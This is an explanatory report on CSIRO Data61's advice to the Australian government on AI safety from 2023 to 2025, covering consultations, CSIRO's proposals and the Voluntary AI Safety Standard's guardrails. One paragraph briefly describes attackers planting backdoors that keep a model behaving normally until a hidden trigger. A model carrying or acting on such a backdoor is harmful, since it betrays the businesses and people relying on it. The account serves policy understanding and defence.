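# CSIRO Data61's advice to the Australian government on safe and responsible AI, 2023 to 2025

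## Who was advising the Australian government on AI, and what did it ask in 2023?

The Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO) is Australia's national science agency. Between 2023 and 2025 it advised the federal government on the safe use of artificial intelligence, largely through Data61, its data and digital research arm. In those years the government consulted the public on AI risks, issued a voluntary safety standard, proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses, and then dropped that proposal. In these policy documents, a guardrail is an obligation or practice for an organisation that develops or uses AI. Engineers also use the word for software that filters a model's output.

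### The institutions

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the Department) ran the consultations. It serves the minister responsible for industry and science, who was Ed Husic from June 2022 to May 2025 and then Tim Ayres. CSIRO answers to the same minister but has its own board and chief executive, and the minister guides it indirectly. In October 2025, Ayres sent CSIRO's chair a statement of expectations that asked for tighter finances and named AI among the agency's research priorities, as Information Age reported in *CSIRO's Data61, manufacturing heads quit*. CSIRO was therefore advising on AI from outside the Department but inside government, and it was relying on about A$916 million of federal funding in 2024–25.

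CSIRO created Data61 after the government announced in May 2014 that it would stop funding National ICT Australia (NICTA), a computing research centre founded in 2002. CSIRO took over NICTA and merged it with its own digital researchers, according to the CSIRO Staff Association's *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with Manufacturing amalgamation* (2026). Data61 shrank while the government was drawing on its advice. The union counts about 120 departures since July 2024, most of them resignations and fixed-term contracts that CSIRO did not renew. It says CSIRO admitted the figure in November 2025, though a CSIRO spokesperson would not confirm it to the news site InnovationAus in April 2026. In May 2026 CSIRO (2026) announced that it was combining Data61 with its manufacturing unit as "CSIRO Technology" and would gradually retire the Data61 name.

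CSIRO founded the National AI Centre in 2021 to help businesses adopt AI, and CSIRO executives credit Jon Whittle, then director of Data61, with leading its creation. In the May 2024 budget, the government set aside A$21.6 million over four years for a "reshaped" Centre inside the Department and a new AI advisory body, according to iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024). The Centre moved to the Department on 1 July 2024, according to CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved*. The government dropped the advisory body before establishing it, as Startup Daily reported in *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025).

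The date the Centre moved from CSIRO to the Department affects what counts as outside advice. When CSIRO answered the Department's consultation in mid-2023, it also hosted the Centre, which the government was funding as part of the same policy. By September 2024, when the Centre published the voluntary safety standard, it was part of the Department, and the Data61 researchers who worked on the standard were contributing from another organisation. But the government had promised the standard in January 2024, while the Centre was still at CSIRO, so any drafting in the first half of that year was done inside CSIRO.

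### Liming Zhu

Liming Zhu has one of the longer records among Data61's researchers in this field. He trained as a software engineer and has a doctorate from the University of New South Wales, where he is also a conjoint professor. He worked at NICTA from 2006 and stayed through the merger. From 2015 to 2025 he was research director of Data61's Software and Computational Systems program, which includes AI engineering, privacy and cybersecurity. He also chaired Standards Australia's blockchain committee from 2016 to 2024, so he knew how technical standards are written before AI standards became a political subject.

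Outside CSIRO, Liming Zhu also worked on AI with international bodies. His author page on the publisher's site InformIT, *Liming Zhu*, lists his work with the AI committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and a group on AI risks and accountability at OECD.AI, the AI policy arm of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It also lists a seat on a "Responsible AI at Scale" think tank at the National AI Centre. CSIRO's *Dr Liming Zhu* credits him with contributing to Australia's voluntary safety standard, national guidance on AI assurance (checking that a system does what its makers claim), and guidance on watermarking and labelling AI-generated content.

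That last list comes from the staff page of Zhu's employer, which does not specify what or how much he contributed to any of the three. A submission or standard with CSIRO's name on it is evidence about CSIRO, but connecting any passage in it with Zhu requires a separate source.

The page gives more detail about his approach, describing responsible AI as a "system-level engineering discipline". CSIRO uses similar language for its whole program. Its *The importance of responsible AI research* puts engineering practices for the whole system, and accountability along the supply chain, ahead of "AI model-level considerations". The idea is that an AI product combines a model with data, ordinary software, users and a workplace, and that many of its risks arise from the combination. A business that buys a chatbot cannot retrain the model, but it can decide what data the chatbot receives, which staff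 check its answers and when to switch it off.

Zhu took up his more senior posts after most of the advice had been given. He became acting director of Data61 when Whittle left on 14 November 2025. After the merger he returned to a research directorship, and CSIRO now lists Katja Digweed as head of the combined unit. Zhu also represents Australia on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of the scientific evidence on advanced AI, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*. The department's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) lists Bronwyn Fox as the representative for the previous edition. Fox was CSIRO's chief scientist when the government appointed her to its AI Expert Group, according to Process Online's *Government announces AI expert group* (2024). CSIRO therefore held Australia's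 seat for both editions, but Zhu did not yet hold it in 2024, when the government was drafting its guardrails.

### The AI Ethics Principles

By 2023 Australia already had a national statement on responsible AI. On 7 November 2019 the government published eight voluntary principles, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) sets out:

- wellbeing (AI should benefit people, society and the environment)
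- human-centred values (it should respect people's rights and autonomy)
- fairness (it should not discriminate unfairly)
- privacy and data security
- reliability and safety
- transparency and explainability (people can find out when AI is significantly affecting them)
- contestability (people can challenge a decision that significantly affects them)
- accountability (identifiable people answer for the system)

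CSIRO says it "co-developed" the principles with the government, while the Department writes that "we designed" them. The drafting history supports CSIRO's account. Earlier in 2019 the Department's predecessor paid Data61 to write a discussion paper, and Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, proposed eight draft principles after workshops in four cities. Five of the eight reached the final list under the same or nearly the same heading: privacy, fairness, transparency and explainability, contestability, and accountability. Wellbeing, human-centred values, and reliability and safety replaced the other three (produce net benefits, do no harm, comply with the law).

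Dawson and colleagues also attached a toolkit, which included auditable impact assessments, internal or external review, monitoring, and risk assessments to classify how risky a given use of AI is. Much of what the Department asked the public about in 2023 had already appeared in this list of optional tools four years earlier.

The principles left engineers a lot to work out. Contestability applies when a system "significantly impacts" someone, and the Department says this threshold depends on the context, the impact and the application. That is reasonable as ethics, but a team building software to sort loan applications still has to decide whether a delayed loan is significant, how long an applicant may wait for a review, and what the system must record so that a reviewer can reconstruct the decision. Two teams could answer these questions differently and both claim to follow the principle.

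CSIRO's researchers studied the difficulty of putting AI ethics principles into practice. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) used the eight principles to frame interviews with people inside CSIRO, which was bringing AI into fields such as health, agriculture and biosecurity. Donnellan (2022), in an article for CSIRO, quoted Whittle calling the step from principles to practice the "next major challenge" for the field. In the same article, Zhu said the project's first aim included "operationalising high-level principles" and its second was to make responsible AI a competitive advantage for Australian industry. His colleague Qinghua Lu said the team was building a tool for scoring ethical risks by likelihood and consequence, and a catalogue of reusable "patterns" for governing AI in organisations, for developers' work and for product features.

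Businesses reported the same gap. Between June and October 2022 the National AI Centre held round tables with 135 organisations, and its *Listening tour* records that the principles were not widely known among participants, who wanted practical guidance on applying them. Some also found that they knew little about their suppliers' AI practices and had little influence over them. These organisations were interested enough in AI to attend a round table about it, so awareness was probably lower elsewhere.

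### The discussion paper

On 1 June 2023 Husic released the Department's discussion paper, "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", together with a rapid scientific report on generative AI from the National Science and Technology Council. ChatGPT had been out for about six months, and other governments were drafting rules. In the discussion paper, Husic acknowledged that Australia already had some safeguards but said it was time to consider whether they were "fit for purpose".

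Economic concerns also motivated the paper. *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of a later Senate report, cites the Department's observation in the paper that Australia had relatively low rates of AI adoption, partly because the public did not trust the technology. *Mind the Gap*, a briefing by the law firm Cornwalls, quotes the paper's stated purpose, which was to find gaps in domestic governance and possible further mechanisms "to support the development and adoption of AI". On this view, safeguards were a way to get more Australians using AI. This reasoning holds as long as the trust that rules create encourages adoption more than their costs discourage it, and a government that came to doubt this would have reason to return to voluntary measures.

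The paper contained 20 questions. RIMPA, an association of information managers, reproduces them in *Supporting responsible AI*, a call to its members. After an opening question on definitions, the Department asked which risks Australia's existing regulatory approaches fail to cover. Those approaches included consumer, privacy, copyright, online safety and criminal law, none of it written with AI in mind. The Department then asked what the government could do without regulating, and CSIRO answered this question by proposing seven initiatives. Further questions covered coordination across government, transparency, and whether to ban some high-risk uses outright.

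One of the Department's questions was what changes Australia's "conformity infrastructure" might need. Conformity assessment means checking that a product meets stated requirements and documenting the result in a record or certificate, as happens with electrical goods. An obligation to use safe AI has little force if nobody is equipped to check whether AI meets it.

The last group of questions concerned a risk-based approach. The final question was whether this approach should be voluntary or compulsory, and whether it should apply to developers, who build AI models or components, or to deployers, who supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service.

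### What "risk-based" means

Under a risk-based approach, the obligations on an AI system grow with the harm it could do. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Calculated risk* (2023) summarises the Department's draft, which had three risk levels. Low-risk systems have impacts that are limited, reversible or brief. Medium-risk systems have ongoing impacts that are hard to reverse, and high-risk systems have impacts that are "systemic, irreversible or perpetual". The draft obligations included impact assessments, notices to people affected, human sign-off on certain decisions, explanations, staff training and monitoring. How demanding they were depended on the risk level. An impact assessment could be a basic self-assessment or be done by independent experts, and monitoring could be internal or involve an external audit.

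The government used spam filters as an example of low-risk AI in its later reply to the consultation, according to Research Professional News' *Australia will strengthen law for "high-risk" applications of artificial intelligence*. If a filter misjudges a message, the recipient can find it in the junk folder. The Department classed self-driving cars that make decisions in real time as high-risk, since nobody can undo a fatal collision. Human sign-off is among the strongest safeguards on the draft's list, but no person can approve each of a car's braking decisions as it happens. The Department also acknowledged in the paper that human oversight may be too burdensome where organisations use AI at large scale.

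Sorting AI systems by risk has other weaknesses. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, a university research centre, pointed out in its submission that some parties have an incentive to rate their own systems too low. The Gradient Institute, a research non-profit, doubted that the approach would target risks specific to a context, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. General-purpose models are even harder to classify, because the same language model can draft a birthday message or help to assess a medical patient. The Department anticipated this problem and asked a separate question about it.

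The Department of Industry, Science and Resources first set a deadline of 26 July. The consultation ran until 4 August 2023, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). It drew 510 submissions, and the Department released 448 of them, according to its *Published responses*. CSIRO was one of several hundred submitters, but few of the others had helped write the principles that the government was starting from.

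### Timeline, June 2023 to 2026

- **1 June 2023:** the Department releases the discussion paper.
- **4 August 2023:** the consultation closes.
- **17 January 2024:** the government publishes its interim response.
- **2 February 2024:** the AI Expert Group meets for the first time.
- **1 July 2024:** the National AI Centre moves from CSIRO to the Department.
- **5 September 2024:** the Centre publishes the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. In the same week the Department releases its proposals paper on mandatory guardrails.
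- **4 October 2024:** submissions on the proposals paper fall due, the date that Robinson and Dawson (2024) gave in *Responsible use of AI*.
- **21 October 2025:** the Department publishes the Guidance for AI Adoption.
- **14 November 2025:** Whittle leaves Data61 and Zhu becomes acting director.
- **December 2025:** the government releases the National AI Plan, with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* as its safety chapter. News outlets report the end of the plan for a permanent AI advisory body.
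- **May 2026:** CSIRO announces the merger of Data61 into CSIRO Technology.

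## What did CSIRO recommend in 2023, and how did the government respond?

CSIRO answered the discussion paper with seven proposals that needed no new law. It repeated them in October 2023 for a parliamentary inquiry into AI in New South Wales. According to CSIRO (2023), the aim was to spread responsible AI practices and so give Australian industry a competitive advantage. The proposals were:

1. guides, playbooks and case studies for priority industries, especially for small and medium-sized businesses
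2. metrics and testing methods for trustworthy AI, with tools to go with them
3. incentives for companies and government bodies to develop and validate new practices and share them
4. a national sandbox, where organisations could experiment with responsible AI in a safe environment
5. connected awareness and training programs
6. a national technology program to inform policy, regulation and international standards
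7. work to identify approaches and "edge cases" that can benefit all Australians

CSIRO gave each proposal only a sentence in New South Wales, but Data61 researchers were publishing on several of the same ideas.

### What the proposals would involve

Small firms mostly buy AI rather than build it. In guidance for business leaders, CSIRO warned that buying a system "does not absolve" a business of responsibility for how the system operates, according to Information Age's *Don't blindly trust AI vendors*. CSIRO expected the buyer to be informed about the system's algorithms, data and objectives. A plumbing firm with six staff can't hire people to ask about these things, as a bank can, so it needs someone to write the questions for it.

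Zhu warned in *Connecting principles and practice*, an article from late 2023, that checklists can create a false sense of progress unless rigorous practices support them. He preferred the "patterns" that Data61 was cataloguing, each recorded with its drawbacks and the situations it suits. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gathered patterns from 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other practitioners. It includes training as a pattern and lists as a drawback that a short course can teach only part of a broad subject. A shared catalogue also needs companies to contribute, but a firm that has paid to discover that a practice fails has little reason to tell its rivals. CSIRO's proposed incentives would have given firms a reason to share such findings.

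The proposal on metrics covered testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which engineers call TEVV. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) defined these terms in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* because AI researchers, software engineers and policymakers were using them differently. Evaluation is the broadest term and includes the other three. Testing means running the system on chosen cases. Verification checks the system against its written requirements, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. Hospital triage software might rank patients exactly as specified but fail validation because nurses can't tell why a patient has moved down the list.

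It is less clear what CSIRO meant by a sandbox. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a product in the real market under relaxed rules, for a limited time and on a small scale. Lu and colleagues included this in their catalogue and noted that applications cost money and that a product may not work as well at large scale. CSIRO wrote only about experimenting in a safe environment, and HSF Kramer quotes CSIRO's federal submission as proposing a "national sandbox platform". Neither phrase mentions relaxed rules, so CSIRO may have meant a shared technical test site.

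An edge case is an unusual situation in which a system that works for most people fails. CSIRO did not expand on that proposal, but elsewhere in its New South Wales submission it described people AI is likely to serve badly. One CSIRO study found that screening tests missed 10 per cent of cystic fibrosis variants in Australia's multiethnic population. Genomic data under-represents people of non-European backgrounds, and a model trained on it would have the same gap.

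Several of these proposals, especially the national technology program, would have created demand for the kind of work Data61 does. CSIRO therefore stood to gain if the government took its advice, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

### Why govern systems and not only models?

CSIRO made four points that applied to all seven proposals: govern the AI system and not just the model, monitor where AI interacts with other technologies, learn from experiments, and consider the supply chain.

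Lu and colleagues had already argued for system-level governance. They said researchers had focused much of their effort on algorithms and on principles that can be expressed mathematically, such as fairness and privacy. But problems can arise at any stage of development, including in parts of a product that contain no AI. Xia, Zhu and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that parks itself. Its model may recognise objects well, but the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles, so it may be unsafe even if the model scores well.

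Zhu used debt collection to make a related point about scale. When people issue collection letters by hand, their inefficiency limits the harm they can do. An automated system may make proportionally fewer errors and still hurt many more people.

An invented example shows how the same model can be fairly safe in one system and harmful in another. Suppose a model compares benefit payments with wage records and flags people who seem to have been overpaid, and 2 per cent of its flags are wrong. One agency passes 1,000 flags a month to its staff, who check payslips before they write to anyone. They catch 18 of the 20 wrong flags, and two people receive a mistaken letter with an officer's phone number on it. A second agency lets the software send a demand for every flag, 100,000 a month, so 2,000 people a month are asked for money they don't owe, and they all join the queue at one small appeals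 office. Clerks working without a model who got 5 per cent of 1,000 letters a month wrong would harm 50 people, so the automated agency sends 40 times as many mistaken demands despite its lower error rate.

An accuracy test would give the model the same score in both agencies. The remedies are outside the model: a human check, a cap on the number of letters, and a pause in collection during an appeal. *Responsible AI Engineering*, the UTS abstract for a later seminar by Zhu, describes this approach as working "without necessarily perfecting the underlying AI models".

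Some faults are in the model itself, however, and CSIRO described two in New South Wales. An attacker can plant a "backdoor" in a model, which then behaves normally until it receives a hidden trigger. A business that tests its whole system on ordinary inputs will probably never find the backdoor. Personal data is also hard to remove once a model has learned from it. Retraining a model like ChatGPT took months, and making a model "unlearn" one person's data was still an open research problem. A business using the model can't fix either fault, however careful it is, which is a reason to read CSIRO's "not just the model level" literally, as a call for both kinds of governance.

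*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reaches a similar position from the opposite starting point, the risks of the most capable models. It accepts that rules for models may need rules for systems alongside them, for instance when another company turns a model into a coding assistant far more capable than the original. But many systems add little to what the model can already do, and the important ones are hard to pick out among so many providers. A regulator can keep track of a handful of leading model developers much more easily than every business that builds on their models.

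CSIRO's supply-chain view offers a partial answer by dividing responsibility among the organisations that control each part. Xia, Zhu and colleagues distinguished six roles, from the producer of a model to the people its decisions affect. They objected that testing done only by producers tends to leave out the organisations that deploy the product. In *What is responsible AI anyway*, Whittle compared responsible AI to a chain in which one weak link makes the whole system fail.

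One practical tool for this is a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components with the version and supplier of each. If a researcher finds a flaw in an open-source component, a clinic can check whether its software contains it. But AI systems change often, so somebody has to keep the list current. *Trust in Software Supply Chains* (2023), which Zhu co-wrote, combines such lists with blockchain and discusses a future equivalent for AI. Blockchain was one of the related technologies CSIRO wanted the government to watch, along with cybersecurity, quantum systems and robotics.

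The productivity research that CSIRO cited most clearly illustrates the case for learning by experiment. Harvard researchers gave management consultants GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. On typical consulting tasks, the consultants worked 25 per cent faster and the quality of their work was 40 per cent higher. On tasks that the researchers had chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, the consultants were 19 per cent less likely to reach a correct answer. A manager who had seen only the first result might have had all staff use the tool for every task, including those where it made them less accurate.

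### The argument over risk levels

CSIRO also saw a particular strength in the risk-based approach that the Department had outlined. HSF Kramer reports that CSIRO thought the approach dealt well with unexpected events. An organisation that manages risk properly keeps looking for new hazards, including those that a fixed list of forbidden practices would miss because its drafters did not foresee them.

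Other submitters disagreed with CSIRO, and the Australian Government recorded their objections that such frameworks cannot reliably predict or quantify risks and would miss unpredictable ones, particularly from general-purpose frontier models (the most capable models of the day). Lu and colleagues observed that ethical risk assessment is often done only once and relies on subjective judgement. A one-off assessment will miss risks that emerge after launch, so CSIRO's claim is plausible for continuous risk management but weak when the assessment is never repeated.

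CSIRO suggested combining the risk-based approach with approaches based on rights, quality, principles and outcomes. HSF Kramer does not elaborate, but the debt example illustrates what each could add. A right to contest a debt would protect people even where the agency had rated its own system low-risk. A quality requirement could set a maximum error rate. Principles such as fairness would guide decisions that no rule covers, and a focus on outcomes would mean counting how many people received mistaken demands.

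The Gradient Institute objected that the approach's controls would not fit each application. A recruitment tool and a diagnostic tool could both be classed as high-risk and face the same obligations, although one is prone to discriminate and the other to miss a tumour. The institute wanted regulators to apply existing law in their own sectors and update it where necessary, with help from a new technical body. It also said the discussion paper had overlooked the dangers of frontier models, and it wanted new standards and international agreements to address them.

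CSIRO and the Gradient Institute both thought that the danger of a model depends heavily on where and how people use it, but they differed over whether a general scheme of risk levels can take account of that. Neither could cite much experience with such schemes, since the European Union was still negotiating its own risk-based law in mid-2023.

### Did CSIRO oppose regulation?

CSIRO's seven non-regulatory proposals answered the Department's question about what it could do without regulating, so they don't show that CSIRO opposed regulating AI. The Department asked for suggestions for regulatory action in a separate question, which is in the list that Cornwalls reproduces. HSF Kramer's survey of the submissions reports no view from CSIRO for or against a new AI law.

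In New South Wales, CSIRO said it "cannot comment on the efficacy of legislation" and gave no response under the headings on the effectiveness of existing laws, the state's own AI policy and the measures other jurisdictions were adopting. But it listed technical issues for lawmakers to consider. For example, "sensitive information" is hard to define because facts that identify nobody on their own can identify a person when combined. CSIRO also called for third-party audits of AI suppliers, because companies struggle to demonstrate compliance through internal processes alone.

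CSIRO's proposed national technology program was meant to inform regulation, which suggests that CSIRO did not oppose regulation altogether. There is some evidence on the other side, because CSIRO cited a European Parliament study which found that unanswered questions in EU data protection law may needlessly hamper AI development. But that finding is about unclear law, and CSIRO could accept it and still want clearer law.

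Zhu and his co-authors also included regulation in their catalogue. Lu and colleagues described a mandatory "building code", under which nobody could sell an AI system until an authority had approved it. They noted that AI laws take a long time to enact and that different countries' rules may be hard to reconcile. Nothing here suggests hostility to regulation as such, although including it in a catalogue is not the same as recommending it. CSIRO seems to have stayed out of the argument over new laws, as one might expect of a government research agency.

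It is also unclear who wrote the advice. The New South Wales submission names only CSIRO, and HSF Kramer also attributes the federal submission to CSIRO, without naming Zhu. The proposals closely resemble Zhu's publications, but the colleagues who wrote those with him, including Lu and Whittle, could equally have supplied the ideas.

### The interim response

The government replied on 17 January 2024. Individuals had sent over a fifth of the submissions, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had also heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at round tables.

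According to the Australian Government, submitters broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were insufficient for systems capable of causing harm. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act, like those under way in the EU, Canada and Korea. The Gradient Institute, a research body, was an exception, favouring existing law for most applications.

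In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic announced three immediate actions. The government would work with industry on a voluntary AI Safety Standard, which it assigned to the National AI Centre. It would also work with industry on voluntary labels and watermarks for AI-generated material. Third, it would set up a temporary expert group to advise on mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings. These guardrails might cover testing, transparency and accountability.

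Set against CSIRO's list, the interim response looks like this:

| CSIRO's proposal | Closest item in the interim response |
|---|---|
| Guides for small firms | The voluntary standard; A$17 million for centres that help smaller businesses adopt AI |
| Metrics and testing methods | Possible mandatory testing before and after release, including by independent experts |
| Incentives to share good practice | A possible requirement to share information on best practices for safety |
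| National sandbox | A record that submitters wanted regulatory sandboxes, but no immediate action |
| Training programs | Possible compulsory training for developers and deployers in some settings |
| National technology program | A promise to consider more support for Australian experts in standards forums |
| Approaches and edge cases that benefit all | A general principle that AI should take account of everyone's needs and abilities |

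CSIRO had proposed encouraging testing, shared practice and training, and the government was considering whether to require them. The government's response also covered watermarking, the expert group, changes to existing laws and special obligations for frontier models, which were not among CSIRO's seven proposals.

The overlaps are weak evidence that CSIRO persuaded the government. CPRC (2023), a consumer research group, also asked for sandboxes, and Communications Alliance (2023), a telecommunications industry body, wanted regulation to address responsibilities along the AI supply chain. The government attributed the idea of a standard to businesses, which had complained that they could not navigate the many principles and frameworks. The A$17 million came from the 2023–24 budget, delivered in May 2023, before the government published the discussion paper. CSIRO may well have had influence,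 but the government could have reached most of the same positions without its submission.

It was also unclear how firmly the government had committed to mandatory rules. In one passage of the interim response, the government wrote that its immediate focus was on "what" mandatory safeguards were appropriate, and in another that it was on "whether" they were appropriate at all. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons took the firmer reading in *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* (2024) and told its clients that regulation was coming. It also listed what the government had yet to decide, including which systems the guardrails would cover, how the obligations would apply to developers and deployers, and whether to ban any uses of AI outright.

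## What did the Voluntary AI Safety Standard ask for, and what was Data61's part in it?

On 5 September 2024 the National AI Centre published the voluntary standard that Husic had promised in January. The acknowledgements in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) are the best evidence of Data61's role. The Centre thanks business and consumer bodies for advice during the consultation, and agencies such as the eSafety Commissioner for reviewing the draft. It uses its strongest wording for Data61, the Gradient Institute and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, which it says "contributed extensive knowledge, experience and expertise" to the standard's development.

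The Centre does not record who drafted which part, and it names nobody at Data61. Zhu's CSIRO staff profile lists the standard among his contributions but gives no further detail. The Centre also thanks its Responsible AI at Scale think tank, of which Zhu lists himself as a member, so he may have contributed through Data61, the think tank or both.

### The ten guardrails

The guardrails contain 116 numbered actions, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* sets out in full. Many use the word "must", but the standard creates no legal duties. An organisation has to meet all ten guardrails only if it wants to adopt the standard completely.

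The first two guardrails cover accountability and risk. An organisation must put a leader in charge of AI, write an AI strategy and train its staff, and it cannot outsource this accountability to a supplier. It then decides how much risk it will tolerate and assesses each AI system against that limit for the particular job the system does. It repeats the assessment after adding safeguards, at regular intervals, and whenever the system or its use changes significantly. This addresses Lu and colleagues' criticism of one-off assessments. But the standard has no fixed low, medium and high levels like those in the Department's 2023 draft, so an organisation can get a lenient rating by setting a lenient limit.

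Guardrails three to five concern data, testing and human control. A deployer must record where a system's data came from and who has rights over it, and must protect the system against cyberattack. Before testing, it writes acceptance criteria, which are measurable thresholds, each tied to a specific harm and justified in writing. If the risk assessment raises a concern about fairness, some criteria should measure fairness. The tests must use data that was not used to train the model, and must cover the whole system as well as the model. Tests of systems built on large language models include red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. The person accountable for the system then decides whether to deploy it, and needs enough skill and authority to intervene later.

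Under guardrails six and seven, an organisation tells people when they are dealing with AI, when AI plays a part in a decision that affects them, and when AI generated the content they are seeing. It must also give them a way to challenge the outcome and make someone responsible for handling challenges. Like the 2019 principle on contestability, the standard sets no deadline for a review, but the organisation has to write down its process, including when it will communicate with people who complain.

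Guardrail eight covers information sharing between developers and deployers in the AI supply chain. Developers should tell deployers about a system's limitations, test results, known risks and training data, as far as they can without revealing commercial secrets. Deployers should tell developers how they expect to use the system, and report faults and unexpected bias. Under guardrail nine, each organisation should keep an inventory of its AI systems, listing each system's purpose, test results and risks, and the people accountable for it. These records are meant to let third parties assess compliance, although the standard does not appoint anyone to do this.

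Under the tenth guardrail, deployers identify the stakeholder groups a system affects and look for every point where it interacts with a person, processes personal data or influences a decision about someone. Where they find potential for harm, they carry out an impact assessment. The results feed into the risk assessment under guardrail two, so a business that works through the list in order will reach this guardrail too late. The first nine guardrails closely match the mandatory ones that the Department proposed in the same week, but the Department's tenth was conformity assessment.

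### Foreign standards and local buyers

Much of this came from two existing documents. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. It does not set accuracy levels for products. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Map" means working out the setting in which a system operates and what could go wrong there. More than 60 of the notes to the Australian guardrails cite ISO/IEC 42001, and seven cite the NIST framework.

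A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 has therefore already done much of what the Australian standard asks, and an exporter can show foreign customers something they recognise. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources overstated this on the standard's web page, where it told businesses that complying with the standard meant they would "also comply with international laws". Both documents are voluntary, and following them does not fulfil a company's duties under the European Union's AI Act.

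The first version applied to both developers and deployers, but most of its detail was for deployers. They are most of the Australian businesses using AI, and the feedback during drafting was that they needed guidance most. The Department left the "more complex" guidance for developers to the next version.

In the meantime, the standard was meant to influence developers through their customers. Nine of the ten guardrails come with procurement advice, most of it about what to put in a contract. A clinic buying diagnostic software, for example, would ask for the supplier's test results, agree with the supplier on who monitors the system after installation, and write both into the contract. A foreign developer might accept these terms to make the sale, even if it had never heard of the standard.

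A bank or a state hospital network could probably insist on such terms, but a small firm that signs up for a chatbot online has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

### The warehouse example

The standard includes four worked examples, and the one on warehouse accidents is the most technical. In it, a fictional manufacturer, ManufaxCo, builds a system called SafeZone. Cameras watch for spills, obstructions and people in dangerous areas, and a voice component lets workers give commands and raise alerts.

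ManufaxCo first sets two acceptance criteria for SafeZone. Recall, the share of real hazards that the system detects, must be above 0.9. The false discovery rate, here the share of alarms that stop work for no reason, must be below 0.3. If 100 real hazards occur, a system that detects 91 and misses nine can pass, provided it raises no more than 38 false alarms (38 out of 129 alarms is 29 per cent). A more sensitive system will usually catch more hazards but also interrupt more safe work. ManufaxCo also requires SafeZone to work with the factory's existing safety measures, so it would not be the only protection against the hazards it misses.

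Five faults then come to light:

| Fault | How ManufaxCo finds it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too many false alarms | Testing in a small pilot | Training data that matches the plant's lighting, camera angles and equipment |
| Voice recognition fails for some accents | Workers' feedback during re-testing | A voice model from another vendor |
| A miscalibrated camera | Monitoring, a month after deployment | New hardware settings and changes to image processing |
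| New machinery absent from the training data | Workers' reports of near misses | Updated training data and more testing |
| Camera blind spots | Assessment by an independent internal team | Better camera placement |

The accent fault arose even though ManufaxCo had set a criterion of at least 90 per cent accuracy across accents and dialects. The voice tests in the example concern the working conditions around machinery, and workers notice the problem. The criterion is also loose. If the model understands 90 workers 95 per cent of the time and the other ten only 45 per cent, the average is still 90 per cent, so ManufaxCo would need to measure each accent separately.

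The near misses caused by the new machinery could also have been avoided. Guardrail two calls for a new risk assessment after a significant change, and adding machines to a warehouse that SafeZone monitors seems to qualify. If ManufaxCo had first tested SafeZone on the new machines, it could have found the gap before anyone was in danger. No one found the blind spots until assessors from outside the development team read the design documents and the pilot's monitoring logs, which was possible only because those records had been kept.

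New training data for the hazard model fixed two of the five faults. The other three were in a bought-in voice component, a camera's calibration and the position of the cameras. Testing the hazard model on clear pictures would not have shown that a forklift could hide a spill from the cameras. The example illustrates the argument for system-level governance that CSIRO made in 2023, but the Centre does not say who wrote it.

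ManufaxCo is an odd example for a standard aimed at deployers, however, because it built SafeZone itself and so could collect new data and update the model. A company that had bought the system could have moved the cameras, but it would have had to ask the supplier to make the other changes.

### Effort and enforcement

The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which replaced the standard, reports feedback the Centre collected on the standard. Technical experts and companies more advanced in AI valued it as a benchmark for their own practices. The main complaint came from industry stakeholders, most of whom wanted shorter advice that was easier to act on and usable by people without technical training, particularly in small and medium-sized firms. A firm with one part-time IT contractor, for example, is unlikely to keep a registry of acceptance criteria.

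The Responsible AI Index, a survey of Australian organisations released on 26 August 2025, had similar results. The Centre reports that 78 per cent of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, but only 29 per cent had implemented the relevant practices. The Index put 12 per cent of organisations in its "Leading" category, up 4 per cent (presumably percentage points) from 2024. Confidence in responsible AI fell among organisations with 20 to 99 employees.

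These figures describe responsible AI in general and do not show how many organisations adopted the standard or whether it caused the rise in the leading group.

In *New Guidance for AI Adoption*, the Gradient Institute answered the complaint about effort: "Done well, AI governance is not a burden". The institute isn't a neutral judge, because it helped to write both the standard and its replacement. Small firms also find it hard to do AI governance well.

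The other weakness is that the standard had no enforcement. A business could ignore all ten guardrails without penalty, or announce that it followed them without anyone checking. The Department replied that existing law already applies to AI, and the standard lists privacy, consumer, negligence and anti-discrimination law among others. One of its examples is the hotel-comparison site Trivago, whose ranking algorithm gave weight to the fees that booking sites paid. The Federal Court found that Trivago had misled consumers and ordered it to pay A$44.7 million. That penalty is a deterrent, but it came after customers had overpaid. It was also for misleading conduct, and no court would fine a company merely for failing to test its system.

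The Department also presented the standard as a preview of future legislation, which gave businesses a reason to start early. That reason became much weaker when the government dropped the proposed mandatory requirements.

### What replaced the standard

On 21 October 2025 the Centre condensed the ten guardrails into six practices:

1. decide who is accountable
2. understand impacts and plan accordingly
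3. measure and manage risks
4. share essential information
5. test and monitor
6. maintain human control

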